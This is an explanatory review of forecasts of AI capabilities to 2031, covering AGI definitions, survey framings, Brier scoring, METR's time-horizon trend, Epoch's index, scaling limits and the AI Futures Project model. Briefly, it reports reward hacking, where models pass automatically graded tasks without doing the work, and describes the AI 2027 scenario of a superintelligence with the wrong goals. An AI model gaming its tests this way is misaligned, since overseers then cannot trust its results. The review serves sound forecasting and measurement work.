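# Forecasts of AI capabilities to 2031: what experts and the public predict

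## What is being forecast, by whom, and in what form

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict, usually with numbers, what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will be using them and how society will have changed as a result. The forecasters include computer scientists, economists, company executives, polling firms and hobbyists on forecasting websites. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system about as capable as people across most mental work. Others concern narrower milestones, such as a score on a test or the length of programming job that a system can finish on its own.

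*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a US research organisation. It finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over about five years, and that the central estimates from markets and computing models now fall in the 2030s. The end of 2031 is therefore within the range that forecasters seriously dispute. The review is more useful as an overview of methods than as a source for exact wordings, because language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors then checked and revised, and it words one much-used survey definition in two different ways.

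### Capability, adoption and impact

Some of the disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, when it is adopted in widely used products, and when it has a measurable impact on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast impact, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

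The length of the gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot requires much less change than rebuilding a factory. Neither precedent is enough to determine how long the gaps will last for AI.

Someone who correctly predicts an AI system's test score for 2031 may still be badly wrong about how many firms will use it, because better performance does not reliably lead to more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) compared 19 kinds of business department, from engineering to marketing. The share of requests going to the company's most advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more over its predecessor on a test of professional tasks. But the correlation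 was only 0.34, which would account for about 12% of the variation between departments and, with 19 data points, could easily be chance.

### How the definition moves the date

Even among forecasts of capability, "AGI" refers to very different systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) takes its figures from LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public. RAND (2025), with the Centre for Future Generations, weighed trends and surveys to judge whether Europe was prepared. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 online survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers.

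| Source | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median expert: 2050, provided it comes before 2100 |
| RAND | Systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, perhaps earlier |
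| Playtech (Cybernews poll) | A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | 22.3% say it already exists; another 43.7% expect it within five years |

Small differences in wording can change a forecast considerably. If AI must be able to do "every occupation", a single occupation it can't do delays the date, and the cost ceiling excludes systems that can do the work but are very expensive. "Most" work and "a wide range" of tasks are much easier criteria to meet. On the loosest of these wordings, about two thirds of those polled think AGI is already here or will arrive by late 2031.

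The respondents differ as well as the wording, and a poll of 103 is small. The research group AI Impacts provides a cleaner comparison because it draws on one pool of respondents, published AI researchers. It asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do so in every occupation. In the newest round, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave even odds of the first by 2042 and the second by 2098.

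Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, and some are not about capability in the same sense. "Transformative AI" originally meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a forecast of it is a forecast of impact. Another definition splits general intelligence into ten mental abilities, drawn from psychological testing, and scores systems on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

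The LEAP question asks when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. This lets the organisers settle the answer by vote, but it makes the forecast one about other people's opinions. The difference matters enough that the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to its account of another question with this framing.

### Years, probabilities and medians

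Forecasters can predict the timing of an event in two ways, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing (how likely is this by 2031?) and the fixed-probabilities framing (by what year is this 50% likely?). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the fixed-years framing in May 2026. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028.

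Suppose five people answer both questions about the same milestone:

| Forecaster | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 2045 | 2070 |
| Chance by the end of 2031 | 60% | 50% | 35% | 15% | 5% |

The median is the middle answer, which here is 2034 for the year and 35% for the probability. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 2031 to 2045 for the year. The average year is about 2042, eight years later than the median, almost entirely because of forecaster E. This is why surveys of dates usually report medians. Even with a median of 2034, two of the five forecasters think the milestone is at least as likely as not by 2031.

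Respondents give different answers under the two framings, although both describe the same curve and should in principle agree. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is a large difference when the question is whether something will happen within five years.

A wide range of forecasts can mean that each person is unsure, or that each is fairly sure but disagrees with the others. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts. For example, experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems in mathematics that carry a prize of a million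 dollars each. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or higher and another quarter gave about 30% or lower.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome assuming that something else is true. LEAP's AGI date is an example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, *if so*, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives an unconditional chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. They imply a chance well under 20% by 2031, on a demanding definition of AGI.

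Conditional forecasts can also show what people disagree about. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up in several hypothetical cases. If two people agree on what would follow from a case and disagree only on whether it will arise, they can at least name the evidence that would settle their disagreement.

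### The forecasters and their methods

Published AI researchers have not been good at predicting dates, despite knowing the technology at first hand. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 older predictions, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction, although the data behind that pattern are limited.

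Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics, and they may know little about AI. Nobody has yet shown whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more for predicting AI capabilities.

Company staff have the advantage of seeing systems before the public does, but they also have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. The firms that spend most on AI are often those with the boldest timelines, so the spending and the timelines are not independent evidence for each other. Views seem to vary by employer even among specialists. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Both groups thought that AI might come to speed up its own development, but the academics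 were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish that this difference holds across the field.

In these studies, "the public" means adults who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Their answers can differ sharply from the specialists'. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

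All these people, and the analysts who work without a panel, rely on some mixture of four methods.

**Trend extrapolation** extends a measured trend into the future. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, the authors expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally acceptable quality.

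A rough projection can use the odds of success instead of the success rate, because a straight-line rise of ten points every five quarters would pass 100% before 2030. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means 2.33 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.56 in five quarters. If they keep growing by that factor for four more such periods, they will reach nearly 14 to 1, or 93%, in the third quarter of 2030. The data don't guarantee that the factor will stay constant.

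**Modelling** derives a forecast from the factors thought to drive AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when that much would be available, and arrived at a median of about 2050. This method requires forecasters to state every assumption, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

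In a **structured survey**, researchers ask a chosen group the same questions and can repeat them later to see whether opinion has changed. Who replies and how the questions are worded can bias the results.

**An open platform or market** lets almost anyone take part, and its forecasts update continuously. Platforms pool stated probabilities. In a market, if a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and trades at 35 cents, the implied chance is about 35%. Markets are poorly suited to questions that take years to resolve, because traders must tie up their money until then. Questions also need an outcome that someone can check, which requires narrower targets. Sarma and colleagues think these probably make market dates for AGI earlier than survey dates.

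Across the four methods, they rate the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. By robust they mean that independent signs agree, though those signs could still be wrong. Forecasters read one another, so their forecasts may not be independent. Forecasts can also change what they describe. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation, but the chip industry came to use it as a planning schedule.

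### Keeping score

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Take two forecasters, one at 80% and one at 40%:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
- It does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe the chance is *p* but announce *q*, your expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Scorers can't judge a forecaster well from one question, so they average over many. They also check calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the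 time.

Clark's 60% forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.16 if the self-building system he predicts exists by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it does not, assuming people can agree on whether a given system counts. Forecasts of AGI have no record of such scores. The nearest substitute is good scores on short, well-specified questions, but these may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

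### The strongest systems in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models in November 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Outside testers found more uneven performance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that the same model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its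 user wants.

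## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many of the best-known forecasts by trend extrapolation start from one METR chart, which plots the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can complete against the models' release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

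The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. AI agents, which act through software tools, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results, explains how it times people on these tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If two people need two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.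 For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

Each model then attempts the same tasks. METR gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. In earlier rounds, METR ran each model about eight times per task, according to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. These runs give METR a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length.

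METR fits a logistic curve to that record. The curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task gets twice as long:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)ᵝ

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls with length. A task of length *h* has odds of success of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one.

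In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If both figures are right, *β* is 1 and the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. The model would then have a 67% chance on an eight-hour task and a 9% chance on a 160-hour one. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

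Models also complete some tasks near their 50% horizon much more reliably than others. GPT-5's horizon fell between one and a half and three hours. On tasks in that range, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. METR rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown. But such a curve looks exponential in its early part, so the data can't rule out that the horizon will level off later.

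### Why the doubling times differ

Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), which took them from METR's chart. The o3 figure comes from METR's 2025 paper, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figure from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The last value is METR's lower bound.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
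| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months, or 207 days, for models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and software. Using the new suite, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Other estimates of the recent trend are close to four months, the figure that *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives for the original chart. Over one year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.4 with a doubling time of 207 days,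 eight with 122 days (four months), and 17 with 89 days.

The fits differ mainly because they cover different periods. METR's longer series, which includes older models, still had a doubling time of 196 days after the revision, so the new tasks did not speed up the trend over the whole history. Growth has been faster recently. In August 2025, before the revision, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A fit that starts in 2024 covers only the faster period, but it also rests on few models, so one unusually good release near the end can make the trend look steeper.

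The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's tracker still mentions a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR calculated with the old task suite, but the later figure for the same model is three hours. When a new suite raises the estimated horizons of recent models and leaves those of the oldest models unchanged, the recent trend becomes steeper.

Tasks may also not get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs almost linearly. So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although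 both are tenfold increases.

That finding strengthens the evidence that the recent acceleration is real. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every 190 days as models crossed most of the easy stretch of the scale. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 100 days, even though models were on the harder part. The weakness of this comparison is the uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. If its horizon was five hours, the doubling time since o1 was nearly 150 days, and if it was 66 hours, about 64 days.

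In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, a little above what the old trend implied. About a month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra concluded that she had been too cautious, although she did not take METR's exact number literally.

### Working the projection

Projecting a date requires counting the doublings between the current horizon and the target length. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times a 16-hour horizon, or just under seven doublings. The table starts on 1 April 2026 and treats Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours as its actual horizon. The third row uses Naam's four hours at 80% success, and the last uses a lower starting point of 3.1 hours.

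| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 122 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) at 50%, from 16 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One work-year at 50%, from 16 hours | December 2027 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One work-year at 80%, from 4 hours | June 2028 | March 2029 | May 2031 |
| One work-year at 80%, from 3.1 hours | July 2028 | May 2029 | July 2031 |

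Every date falls before the end of 2031, even with the oldest and slowest doubling time and the stricter success rate. In 2025, METR's researchers projected that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work. Even in the slowest column, AI now reaches month-long tasks about two years before the end of that period.

An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon was eight hours instead of 16, each forecast date would be one doubling time later, or three to seven months. Increasing the doubling time from 89 to 207 days delays by 27 months the date when AI can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person a work-year.

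Extending the same trend lines to the end of 2031 gives 50% horizons of about nine work-years at the slowest rate, 1,200 at the middle rate and 100,000 at the fastest. The last two figures have no practical meaning, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes 1,200 work-years. METR also counts only coherent tasks that people can't trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. If progress continues at either of the faster rates, forecasters will need a different measure well before 2031.

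### Weak points in the measurement

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used for Mythos Preview, and the projection starts at that point. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete some of the hardest. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. Lee quotes David Rein of METR telling readers that "we really mean it" when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy.

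METR responded in November 2026 with more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, using almost entirely AI-written code. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some skilled people fail is harder than the times from successful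 attempts suggest.

An error that affects all tasks equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons grew faster than the chart shows.

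Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is harsher. It argues that METR drew its human testers from a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that its results have almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The first complaint applies mainly to the length of the time horizon, since a sample that is consistently too fast or too slow doesn't change the doubling time. The second complaint, which concerns the tasks, is stronger.

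Cheating also affects the score, and a new decision about what counts as cheating can change it as much as a new model does. Because programs mark METR's tasks, a model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If a model passes half of its 16-hour tasks but reviewers find that a fifth of those passes were hacks, its success rate falls from 50% to 40%. If the odds of success fall by the same factor at every task length and *β* is 1, the horizon drops from 16 hours to 10.7, which delays the projected dates by more than half a doubling time.

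### Clean tasks and real work

METR's times reflect how long a task would take someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. A person who knows the code may need much less time. METR's tasks are also far tidier than most jobs. They rarely require people to coordinate with others, economise on scarce resources or recover from serious mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

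The exponential pattern seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends, but the lengths of the time horizons differed greatly between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so AI has no single time horizon.

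Models seem particularly weak at judgment. In one of the new tasks in METR's November update, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has improved coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good.

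The best evidence on real work now comes from AI companies, though it covers only their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

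Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that METR-style extrapolations are badly wrong. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times the OpenAI estimate and 41 times the Google one. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

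He is right about the gap in level. Whether growth is also slower depends on the success rate. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to two hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is much less certain, because it extends the curve far below the task lengths in either band, and researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. But it agrees with Naam's finding. The length of task that agents can complete half the time seems to be growing quickly, but they still seem unreliable on short tasks.

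METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon. If OpenAI's experience is typical, that expectation is too optimistic for real work. If the 80% horizon starts at Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach one work-year in December 2029 at a doubling time of 89 days, February 2031 at 122 days and January 2034 at 207 days. Those dates assume that reliability on real tasks starts to improve as fast as it did on METR's benchmark.

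Work by Epoch AI's own staff supports similar caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's general measure of capability, on tasks from Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Epoch's capabilities index

That measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks in a statistical model that estimates how able each AI is and how hard each benchmark is. It does not depend on timing people. Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks, and can switch to newer benchmarks once every leading model gets top marks on the old ones. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

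In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best ECI score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. If that continues, it would rise by almost 80 points from October 2026 to the end of 2031, about four times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It is hard to say what a system with that score could do. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every 122 days.

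This matches the middle column of the projection, but it isn't independent support, because the rule comes from models on METR's chart. It also has the same problem as the chart when applied to real work. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam contrasts this estimate with the task lengths he finds inside companies, which are measured in minutes.

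Anthropic's index has recently risen faster still. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and found that its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic had METR redact important evidence from the report, so outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters for extrapolation because acceleration that comes from AI's help could continue without ever larger budgets,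 an idea that the AI Futures Project builds into its model.

### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

Training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, doubling every six months. Over the long run, the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled every seven months. The two trends need not move together, but a shortage of compute would remove one of the main reasons to expect task length to keep growing at this rate.

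In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Constraint | Largest feasible training run |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

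Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. That is enough for the fourfold annual trend to last until 2030. Power is the tightest limit. Epoch expected a single site to draw one to five gigawatts at most, so the largest runs would probably have to spread across several sites. The range for data is so wide because nobody knows how much models will gain from images, audio and video once new human text runs short.

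In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch again judged that scaling could probably continue until 2030, which would require hundreds of billions of dollars and several gigawatts of power. By extending benchmark trends, it projected AI that could write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. Epoch was therefore projecting useful research assistants, a much more modest forecast than a literal reading of a 1,200-year time horizon.

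Money may be a tighter limit than physics, because investors must keep believing that the next system will pay for itself. Epoch thought that spending on this scale would be justified if AI companies' revenue kept growing at its recent pace. The median OpenAI researcher's AI usage in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This suggests that some people find these systems worth very large sums, although OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own systems and few other employers could afford them for every worker.

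The recent rate of progress could also slow while total compute keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January revision, attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. Once it uses a sizeable part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post predicts that the trend will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had made progress somewhat faster but had not produced very large jumps. A return to the 207-day rate would still bring a work-year horizon on METR's benchmark before the end of 2031, at either success rate. On the real research tasks that Naam examined, it would delay the 80% milestone to 2034.

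## The AI Futures Project's model and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known forecast of fast AI progress. It has revised its dates at least four times since April 2025, first to later years and then to earlier ones. Its forecasters started from METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, but they let AI's contribution to research change the speed of progress. That makes their dates much more sensitive to assumptions than dates read from a straight line on METR's chart.

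### The scenario and its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. During 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates all its coding, then the rest of its research, and then reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task). The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. The most widely circulated summary is that *AI 2027* predicts a superintelligence with the wrong goals by the end of that year.

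The authors said they were aiming for accuracy, but a story has to pick one course of events out of many. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland guessed that the team had given a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to AIs developing the particular goals they have in the story.

They picked the year in a similar way. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when a forecaster sees a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, and spread the other 45% over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

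At publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the key milestone, a "superhuman coder", was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a leading company's whole coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Readers who took 2027 for the two forecasters' median were therefore one to three years too early.

### From the brain to the benchmark

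In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the tools behind the scenario with a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like many earlier forecasts, it starts from computing power. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both expected it in the late 2020s.

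Cotra's 2020 report looked instead at the computing needed to *train* a brain-like system. It counted better algorithms as extra computing power, and the combined total is called effective compute. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its new methods make each operation three times as effective, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, kept the human brain as a reference point and added a feedback loop in which effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more research tasks. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE predicts it in 2034.

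Like earlier models, the AI Futures Project's model includes effective compute and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. But it doesn't use the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AI will need, because the group thinks METR's time horizons are now better evidence.

### How the model gets to a date

The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project extends METR's trend until it reaches a horizon that the group thinks would be long enough for such an AI. The model ties the horizon to effective compute rather than directly to the calendar, so slower growth in chips, money or staff delays the date, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

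They also usually assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, which they call superexponential growth. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

A simplified calculation without feedback separates the two assumptions. It starts from Naam's 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, and the first doubling takes 122 days.

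| Horizon required at 80% success | Every doubling takes 122 days | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | March 2029 | April 2028 |
| Three work-years | October 2029 | June 2028 |
| Any length whatever | Never | August 2029 |

Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. That brings the date forward by a little over six months if each doubling takes 122 days, by nearly 11 months at METR's older rate of 207 days, and by only about ten weeks if the doublings speed up. The shape of the curve matters more than the required horizon. The accelerating curve reaches three years more than 15 months before the exponential curve does, and it passes every finite horizon before the exponential curve reaches three years.

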